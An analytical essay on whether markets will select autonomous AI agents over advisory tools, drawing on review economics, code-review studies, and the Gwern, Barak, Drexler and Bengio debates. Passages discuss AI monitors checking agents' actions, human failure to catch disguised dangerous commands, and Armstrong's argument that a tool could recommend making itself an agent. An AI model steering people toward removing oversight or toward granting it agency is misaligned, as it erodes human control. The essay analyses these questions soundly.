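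"Loss per error" means the loss to the firm, so it includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that the firm has to pay for it. The rule also uses averages, which understate the value of review to a firm that one very bad mistake could bankrupt. It doesn't account for mistakes that come in groups, either. Many copies of one model might misread the same form, and a reviewer who noticed the first case could prevent the rest.

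Gwern accepts that fears of rare disasters, correlated failures and regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he says "the pressure will always be there". It is always there in the sense that reviewers always cost money. But in the bottom row of the table, a firm that dropped its reviewer would save $20 a job and lose $1,000, so competition would favour a firm that kept one.

The rule also assumes that a firm reviews every job or none. Suppose 80% of the mistakes occur in a tenth of the jobs and the firm can tell which tenth. Reviewing only those jobs costs $2 per job, averaged over all jobs, and prevents $8 of losses at $1,000 per error, whereas reviewing every job costs $20 to prevent $10. Selective review can therefore save money even when full review would not. The AI would act without approval on nine jobs out of ten, so the system would still be an agent, though one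 that sometimes asks for permission.

Some mistakes come from not knowing what the customer wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to tell an agent. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building and dozens of other things, too many to list in advance. Shahidi and colleagues expect the complexity of people's preferences to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents. If they are right, people would keep choosing their own houses even if AI read every building survey correctly.

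### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

The share of errors that reviewers catch is probably the hardest number in the rule to estimate, and it can change over time. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which human players may consult chess programs during a game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were winning by leaving most of the play to programs and choosing well among the suggested moves. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including slips of the mouse. According to Gwern, people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

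The break-even rule assumes that reviewers never make things worse, which stopped being true in chess. A small rate of wrong interventions can cancel the benefit of review. In the job where a mistake costs $1,000, a review prevents $10 of losses on average. If the reviewer also overrules one in a hundred of the AI's correct decisions, and each of those mistakes also costs $1,000, this adds $9.80 of losses. The firm then pays $20 for a review that saves it 20 cents on average.

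Chess may exaggerate how quickly reviewers become useless, because everything relevant is on the board. A loan officer may have heard that an applicant's employer is about to close, while the program has only the application form. Gwern also cites aviation, where he says human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents, and he doubts that pilots make flying safer overall. But accident figures leave out the flights on which a pilot prevented a crash, so they aren't enough to tell whether he is right.

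*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two improved results where people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made results worse where the AI was better.

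This is the same pattern as in chess, and if it still holds, reviewers will more often make results worse as AI improves. However, the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested systems much weaker than today's. The comparison is also demanding, because it sets the pair against whichever partner did better alone, and an employer may not know in advance which that will be.

More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Its standard settings used to require the user to approve each action, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of the requests. This figure is weak evidence about whether they were paying attention, because if 98% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfect reviewer would have approved 98% of them.

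In a test that Anthropic reported in 2026, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which software decides whether to allow an action, caught it 89% of the time. If human reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions instead of half, the review in the earlier example is worth $2.72 instead of $10.

Instead of choosing between a human reviewer and no reviewer, the firm can also use an automated check. Adding a human reviewer then helps only if the person catches mistakes that the check misses. Suppose that both detection rates from the test applied to ordinary mistakes, and that people caught 13.6% of whatever got past the software. If each error cost $1,000, a human review would prevent about 30 cents of losses. If each cost $100,000, it would prevent about $30, which would still just justify paying $20 for the review. People could do much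 better if they noticed different kinds of mistakes from the software, or worse if the remaining mistakes were the hardest to see.

Anthropic also cited serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its automated check is better.

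Reviewers who supervise agents all day may also gradually lose the skills they need to check the agents' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average.

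Bodkin and colleagues think companies can resist this. They cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others, which found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on that work has to wait. Because the auditors examine only a sample, this would cost less than a careful human review of every change, but most changes would not get such a review.

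### How much freedom do users give AI agents?

People who use agents face this trade-off in practice, and Stein's data on agents' connections to outside services contain one sign of demand for agents that can act. By February 2026, connections that let an agent change something accounted for 65% of downloads but only 36% of what developers had published. Among packages from registered companies, their share of downloads rose from 21% to 71% over the sixteen months.

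These percentages are rough. He used a language model to classify each connection as reading, analysing or acting, and human experts agreed with it 81% of the time. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages had download figures. He also had to count each download as one use of every connection in the package, which gave more weight to packages with more connections. He warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

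Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited how many steps the agents could take before a person intervened, typically to ten or fewer.

As the break-even rule would suggest, most of the connections that act support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. Even in high-stakes occupations, they tend to handle the less serious tasks. Medical ones, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Finance is an exception. The number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein found a trend towards payments in cryptocurrency, which are hard to reverse. He did not measure how much money the agents moved or how often a person approved the transfers.

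Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces the research. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, at a rate of around 9% compared with 5% after about ten sessions, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki.

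Experienced users seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work and interrupting it when something looks wrong. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Watching takes less of the user's time, but it only works if they notice the problem before the damage is done. A programmer can usually do this, but someone supervising a crane might not be able to.

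The longest uninterrupted runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Since the long runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, Anthropic concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. If so, users' trust limited autonomy more than the technology did. Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing a setting as they got to know the product. The people who reach 750 sessions are also probably those who liked working with an agent from the start.

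On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users were already skipping the approval step, and Anthropic changed the product to match, which is how market selection should work if P2 is right. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. Anthropic expected to extend the default to them later, but a bank would plausibly want more time to consider the change than a hobbyist would.

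Large companies are adopting agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion said their companies were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The 2026 figure comes from 595 respondents and doesn't show how many of those agents act without approval.

So far, the survey gives little sign that agents are replacing tools. Across companies of all sizes, 47% of respondents said they were scaling chatbots and only about 20% said the same of agents, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. Many companies evidently buy both. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share of any function. McKinsey counts only agents built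 on foundation models (large general-purpose models), so the 3% presumably excludes conventional factory robots. Still, the companies that are replacing human approval with autonomous AI are mostly doing so in work done on computers rather than in physical work.

### Who reads the extra code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of what happened to reviewers at one software company, following 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

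Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with coworkers in the same month, and attributed an increase by a factor of about 1.46 to AI. They consider even this closer to a best case than an average, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

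The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received a human approval with no comment stayed at about half.

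The total amount of human review rose even though the percentage of changes reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed about 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end there were about 310, of which people reviewed roughly 211 and left 99 unreviewed. The company was using more than twice as much human review as before, but it was also letting through about nine times as many changes without any. A firm can add reviewers and still have AI do more and more work that no human has approved.

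The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. It would probably have risen if the lost human reviews had been catching many serious faults, so this is some evidence that those reviews were not worth the effort. But the automated reviewer may have caught the faults instead, or the company may have kept people reviewing the riskiest changes. He and colleagues add that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they cannot rule out slower damage.

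Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The later figure works out to about $19 for each of 44.3 pull requests, which is not negligible compared with the cost of a few minutes of an engineer's time. When the AI costs this much to run, removing the reviewer would save a much smaller share of the total cost than in the $11 and $1 example.

Open-source projects, whose code is public, show less change. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. Their sample covers 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, much as they had in 2024. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when each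 contributor counts equally. The difference seems to come from a small number of very active people rather than a general habit of accepting AI code without review.

Review was much rarer for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each completed at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, too many for anyone to read carefully. Their review rate fell from about 50% in 2024 to below 30%. Among projects active throughout, the later rate was about 40%, so part of the fall reflects a change in which projects were active. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only where it left traces, which they found in 17% of pull requests by the end, so some of the code they classed as non-AI was probably AI code.

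### From code to finished software

Pull requests are only a step towards the usable software that customers pay for. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced AI's effects through to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because too many developers in the same period might have been using AI privately.

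The study covers three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete whole tasks unattended. The table gives the estimated output of a developer who had adopted all three, relative to using none.

| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
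| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks later in production, where people still have to review changes and launch products. In their model, each stage combines output from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

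A simplified version of one stage shows how strong this limit is. Let *X* be the output arriving from the previous stage and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Y = (0.5 × X⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles *X* while *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 21%. If *X* grows without limit, *Y* rises by only 26%. As with Amdahl's law, improving the AI's part soon adds little, and any further gains must come from the human part.

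This can support either side of the argument about P2. Agents currently deliver much less finished software than their output of code suggests, so their advantage over tools is smaller than it looks. But a company that could safely automate the human stages would gain a great deal, as Gwern argues. The data also suggest that each generation of AI has reached further down the chain. Autocomplete seems to affect only the writing of code, while agents also contribute to later stages.

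However, much of what people do in those later stages is decide what to build, whether it is ready, and how to persuade customers to try it. This work would remain if a company dropped code review, so even fully automating approval could increase releases only modestly.

Customer demand may also be a bottleneck, since a developer who dismissed every reviewer to release apps faster would still have to find people to use them. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that more new applications had appeared overall since mid-2025. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new applications are worse or customers need more time to discover them, and their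 data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

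## Can an AI that only advises be as capable as one that acts?

Bottlenecks in reviewing and selling software hold back both tools and agents. Gwern's second argument is that an agent would outperform a tool even if human approval took no time, because a system that can choose its actions also learns and reasons better. If tools were the more intelligent systems instead, customers might gladly wait for their advice, and P2 would be hard to defend.

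### Learning by choosing

Suppose an engineer knows that a plastic starts to warp somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, and she wants to find the temperature to within a tenth of a degree. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of 1,000 tests. A system that chooses its tests can start at 50 degrees, go to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so it needs only ten. In general, reducing the error to a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε random tests but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones. Gwern cites theoretical results of this form for toy problems. For the design of ordinary statistical experiments, he cites possible gains of 50% or more, which are useful but much smaller.

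Gwern finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute before it answers. Other programs can choose the network's training examples or even design the network. At the outermost level, a system can run experiments in the world.

AlphaGo shows how much a system can gain by acting and learning from the results. Its developers first trained it to predict moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, with winning as the reward, and became superhuman, partly by exploring positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern's other example is a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random arm movements would probably include no successful grips, because a grip takes a long sequence of precise movements. The system has to try its best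 sequence, see what happens and build on the result.

However, some of these choices don't make a system an agent in the sense that matters for P2. Language models that only answer questions also choose which parts of their input to concentrate on, and this changes nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo learned by acting, but its owners could still have used it to suggest moves to a human player. Likewise, the engineer could run the ten tests herself and let a tool pick the temperature for each one. Gwern's argument is therefore stronger as advice about how to train an AI than about whether to sell it as a tool or an agent. It applies most directly to a product that must keep learning from its own actions when a person would be too slow or clumsy to carry them out, as with the robot arm.

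### An agent can always decline to act

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can turn itself into a tool by only communicating, so it will do as well as the tool where acting is useless, and it can do better where acting helps.

To put this more formally, let a policy be a rule for what to do in every situation. Let *T* be the set of policies that only communicate, *A* the set of all policies, and V(π) how well policy π does the job. Since *A* includes everything in *T*,

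max V(π) over *A* ≥ max V(π) over *T*

The proof is correct, but it allows tools and agents to be equally intelligent, as Gwern acknowledges. He also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time for exploration to pay off.

A bigger problem is that the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a developer has to compare the agent and the tool they could build on the same budget. An amphibious car can match an ordinary car on the road by staying out of the water, but if both cost $30,000, the ordinary car will probably be nicer to drive. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train. He still expects them to outperform tools, by a margin that grows as computers improve and tasks get harder.

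Some evidence suggests that training for one ability can weaken another. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested language models that kept training on ordinary text while they learned to reason by trial and error. The extra text improved their prediction of unseen text in all eight training configurations, but usually made them worse at reasoning. This is only mild evidence against applying the superset proof when spending is equal, because the improvement in prediction was under 2% in the paper's basic setting.

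The proof also leaves out safety, because V measures only how well a policy does its job. An agent that can decline to act may still act when it shouldn't. A buyer who worries about this might reasonably prefer a system that can only advise.

### The forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, answered Gwern's essay in the discussion below his own post, *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. He therefore suggests treating strength as a property of the whole system. He thinks a large language model can add intelligence to a system in the same way, with no goals of its own and a person or an AI agent driving it.

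Barak's argument is based on how developers build these models. They start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous fixed collection. Then they adapt it, often with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Barak estimated that pretraining takes 99.9% of the computation used to train a model like GPT-3.5. He argued that nobody could make trillions of adjustments to a model if it had to act and collect a reward before each one. If intelligence grows with computation, most of an agent's intelligence must come from pretraining, in which the model only predicts.

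Barak's view conflicts with P2 less than it might seem. He accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that humans needn't always be in the loop. He describes the relation between tools and agents as specialisation, and one of his examples is a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. A bank that buys this system has bought an agent, wherever its intelligence came from. Barak could be entirely right about training, and agents could still take over the market. The main difference he expects is that many agents with competing goals could use the same predictor, which makes a single dominant AI less likely.

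The share of computation is also a poor measure of how much each stage contributes. An ignition key accounts for very little of a car's cost, but the car won't start without it. Barak made his estimate in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so the 99.9% may no longer hold.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

Researchers have since tried to measure how much each stage contributes. A common method is to give a model *k* attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once, a score known as pass@k. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts at a problem has a roughly 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. If reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 80%, the model would be far more useful, but its pass@64 would hardly change. Comparing scores at small and large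 *k* therefore helps show whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable.

Yue and others made this comparison in 2025. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given only a few attempts, but that the original models often caught up when given many. This favours Barak, since it suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of the ability. *Primitives and Paths* cautions that a score over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a model can solve by reasoning.

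*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. This also supports Barak's view, though a model can sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, and 29 easy problems are weak evidence about research mathematics. The paper also found that much longer training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. It concludes that short reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, while sustained training can add modest new ones.

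Pretraining also seems to determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a controlled setting using chess. The better a model was at prediction, the better it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Its rate of improvement rose roughly in line with the amount of pretraining data, and a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. This supports Barak's account of where the ability comes from. But it also means a developer with a better predictor has more to gain from reinforcement learning, so progress on Barak's forklift could strengthen the incentive to add it.

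The results are more favourable to Gwern on unfamiliar tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could produce gains that persisted even when the model had 128 attempts at each problem. This happened only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could already do. The paper argues that earlier studies disagreed because those that found no new ability had tested ordinary maths and coding, which pretraining covers well.

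Gwern can also point to *RLP* (2025), which moved reinforcement learning into pretraining. Models trained this way did better than models that only continued to predict text, especially on difficult reasoning, and kept an advantage after later training. If this works at larger scales, it will be harder to distinguish a predictive core from a thin layer of reinforcement learning. But the method reinforces reasoning in text, so a developer could still sell the result as a tool.

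Barak is mostly right about the source of current models' abilities on familiar problems, and Gwern has a good case where training data is scarce. But a buyer may not care much whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps and can't correct mistakes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the agent finishes in about 0.6% of attempts. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, it finishes in about 90%. Reinforcement learning could therefore turn an agent nobody would buy into a valuable one without teaching it anything the original model couldn't occasionally do.

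Trial and error is also much cheaper in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check candidate solutions in mathematics and program search at negligible cost, so systems can generate and score huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. This weakens Gwern's argument as it applies to much of the physical world, at least until simulations are good enough to replace some of the tests. But expensive tests also make it more important to choose the right ones, and a tool could do that if scientists were willing to run the experiments.

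### Could many services replace one agent?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether anyone needs a general-purpose agent and proposes Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative. In his summary of the report, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translation program would qualify because it would stop once it finished the translation, even though it might need to know a lot about history and engineering.

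The services would be comprehensive because one of them would create new services. It might train a new system or combine several old ones if a customer wanted something that no existing service could do. Drexler says the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). Together, the services could do whatever a general agent could, without any single system pursuing one goal across all those tasks.

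Drexler's services can act as well as advise. His own example of efficient learning is the self-driving car. The manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains the software centrally, tests it and sends out an update, instead of having each car learn to drive from its own experience. *N* cars collect a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would take. Each car also needs less human help. Suppose there are 1,000 situations in which a car must ask a person what to do the first time it meets them. One car learning alone would ask 1,000 times. In a fleet of 100,000 that shared every answer immediately, the average car would ask 0.01 times.

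This is a good reply to Gwern's claim that the best learners must be autonomous agents, because the cars can act while the learning happens elsewhere under the developer's control. But it doesn't support tool AI, because if Drexler is right, the market could fill with bounded systems that act physically, like the single-purpose machines that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measures allow for. P2 would then hold for many tasks even though nobody had a reason to build a general agent.

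Shah agreed that services would probably come first but doubted they would stay ahead. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on a whole task had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts, and robotics seemed to be following the same pattern. Once someone could build a single general agent, he expected it to outperform a collection of services at most tasks. The essayist Scott Alexander raised a similar worry in *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex. People choose which books to read and whose advice to seek, and he wondered whether AI systems that made such choices would eventually outperform those that didn't. If services were less effective than agents, he expected pressure to build agents.

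It is hard to tell from large language models which side of this dispute was right. One model can now translate, write code and summarise contracts, which is much closer to Shah's expectation than to a separate program for each job. But a model that answers one request and stops still fits the definition of a service. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. A definition that fits such different technologies is useful for describing AI systems but doesn't help much in predicting which ones will sell.

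Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of Shah's summary, objected that someone could ask a planning service for a way to cure cancer and receive a plan that involved deceiving or killing people. The service would have stayed within its limits on time and computation, but those limits wouldn't constrain what happened when somebody carried out the plan. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the service. He thought this would be easier to address, though he couldn't really say why. Drexler warns in his report that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that several services working together could start to behave like an agent.

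### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a highly capable AI that only predicts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI. Its two main parts are a world model that generates theories to explain the available data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

Both parts have to keep track of uncertainty. Instead of relying on the theory that looks best, the system should weigh the answers of all the plausible theories. In standard Bayesian notation, with *T* now standing for a theory, the probability that an action causes harm is

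P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, *T*) × P(*T* | data)

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. The theory that the pipe is sound has a 90% probability and implies a 1% chance of an accident. The theory that the pipe is corroded has a 10% probability and implies a 40% chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. If the plant allows at most 2%, the system should block the action. A system that considered only the likelier theory would have reported 1% and let the agent go ahead.

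For this to work, the probabilities must be calibrated, so that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. The predictor must also have no incentive to distort its answers. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop the idea, describes two safeguards. The first is to teach the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a manual calls the valve safe, the system must explain why its author wrote that, rather than simply repeat the claim. The second, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, is never to reward the system for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world that the system cannot influence, because an election forecast, for example, might otherwise affect the vote it was predicting.

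Bengio and colleagues hope to use Scientist AI to speed up research, check the actions of AI agents, and help develop more advanced AI safely. They argue that scientists can turn its probabilities into experimental designs, which would make reinforcement-learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery. This answers part of Gwern's argument, because Scientist AI could identify the most informative temperature at which to test the plastic. This approach doesn't help much with skills like gripping, which a machine has to practise.

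*AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of the second use. An agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and separate software compares these with fixed limits before it allows the installation. Such a check could be much faster than a human reviewer. But TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio telling the Guardian that the predictor must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. Training a system that capable would be very expensive, and a firm would also pay to run it for every action it checked.

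LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. The main result so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a mathematical safety case by Bengio and fifteen others. They argue that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers and nothing in the training rewards that. Their argument doesn't establish that the predictor would be as capable as the best agents.

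Developers have already put agents to work on research. A system called The AI Scientist handles the whole process from idea to finished paper, and one of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025, according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). A workshop paper is a modest achievement, but it puts this approach ahead of a predictor that is still being built. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories still pursue autonomous agents because of the prospect of quick profits and lower costs.

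Even a successful Scientist AI might not reduce the demand for agents. A company that sold it as a check on agents would need customers who used them, and the check would make those agents safer to buy. An engineer could also turn the predictor into an agent quite easily, by writing a program that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, and executes it. The safety case acknowledges that its guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in an agentic system.

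### Would tools stay tools?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made much the same point to Barak. He agreed that training a network to predict text mostly produces intelligence without agency, but said that the result is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition gives people a reason to do it. His example was AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue tasks by itself.

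Kokotajlo goes further and expects that human-level AI agents, once possible, will outcompete the combinations of humans and tools then in use in every important competition, including those for money, power and knowledge. He compares agents to vehicles. A dirt-bike rider helps to steer by shifting their weight, but passengers in most powerful vehicles are dead weight because they can contribute so little. He thinks people who work with AI on sufficiently hard problems will likewise have little to contribute. He also argues that developers will get agents if they simply select for fast learning and high scores across many different environments, and that getting a powerful system without agency would take something clever and costly.

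Chess fits this prediction well, since human players went from improving a program's moves to making them worse. But "every important competition" is a strong claim. A person may still contribute by knowing what the customer wants, or because the law requires a person to sign. If an agent matched people at everything, including judging what customers want, a human partner would add little almost by definition. It is harder to say what happens before then, when the AI is better at some parts of the job and the person at others. P2 also doesn't need agents to win everywhere, since it would matter a great deal if they won only in driving, warehousing and construction.

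Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool could recommend the change itself. His argument is short:

1. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control.
2. One of those resources is the AI, which may be uniquely good at getting things done.
3. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

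This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated project that had this side effect, or one that required people to keep consulting the tool and following its advice. Such a plan becomes more attractive as the AI gets smarter.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't rule out suggesting a plan that creates an agent. He is right, but whether a tool could suggest such a plan depends on which plans it can consider. A map application searches over roads, so it will never suggest turning the phone into a driverless car, but a general planning system has no such restriction. Armstrong acknowledged that he had described a toy case, and that working out how far it applied to real systems would be a much longer project.

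His argument also assumes that the AI would be more effective as an agent, which is roughly what P2 claims, so it can't provide independent evidence that agents are better. It does suggest that if agents are better, tools will help people find out, and that this could happen without any scheming. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot how to process refunds more cheaply might get a sensible suggestion to start by letting the software approve the small ones.

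## What does economic theory say a market selects for?

A manager who takes a chatbot's advice about refunds changes only one office. For agents to take over a market, the change also has to spread. That step depends on P3, the claim that markets multiply whatever delivers more. Since 1950, economists have debated a closely related claim, that competition leaves only the firms and investors that act rationally.

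### Profit without a plan

Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximise profit" is useless as advice to a manager because every decision has a range of possible results. If one product has a higher average return and another has a smaller chance of a ruinous loss, nothing settles in advance which maximises profit. It is easy to see afterwards whether the firm made money. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their motives or reasoning.

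He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only that road has traffic. Someone who knew where the stations were could have predicted this without knowing anything about the travellers. If the stations moved to another road, the travellers stranded there could set off again, those on the first road would run out of petrol, and the traffic would shift to the new road.

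One of Alchian's examples resembles automation. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that already used little labour relative to their machinery now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour even though no manager decided to cut it. Haulage could become driverless in the same way if companies that started out with driverless lorries outlasted companies that never considered them.

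This is good support for P3, but the winner only has to beat the rivals that exist. As Alchian put it, someone wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". How common a design becomes depends on how likely somebody is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. The market can't select a cautious agent that nobody builds, even if it would have outsold everything else.

Luck is also easy to mistake for fitness. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has sold agents successfully for ten years may have a better design, or it may be one of a few lucky survivors out of many that tried.

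### Do survivors act as if they were rational?

Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion in 1953 that economists can treat surviving firms as if they maximised their returns. He argued that a firm might make its decisions by habit or at random, but it will prosper if they happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximiser, and otherwise it will tend to lose resources. He compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are densest where they would be if each leaf were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, even though leaves don't try to do anything. Evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both now claim Alchian's paper for their side, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of how he came to write it.

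"As if" matters for the argument about AI because, even if Friedman is right that the market fills with products that behave as if they sought profit, it doesn't follow without P4 that any of them seeks anything. For example, a best-selling spreadsheet may have exactly the features that a program trying to win customers would have chosen, but the programmers chose them.

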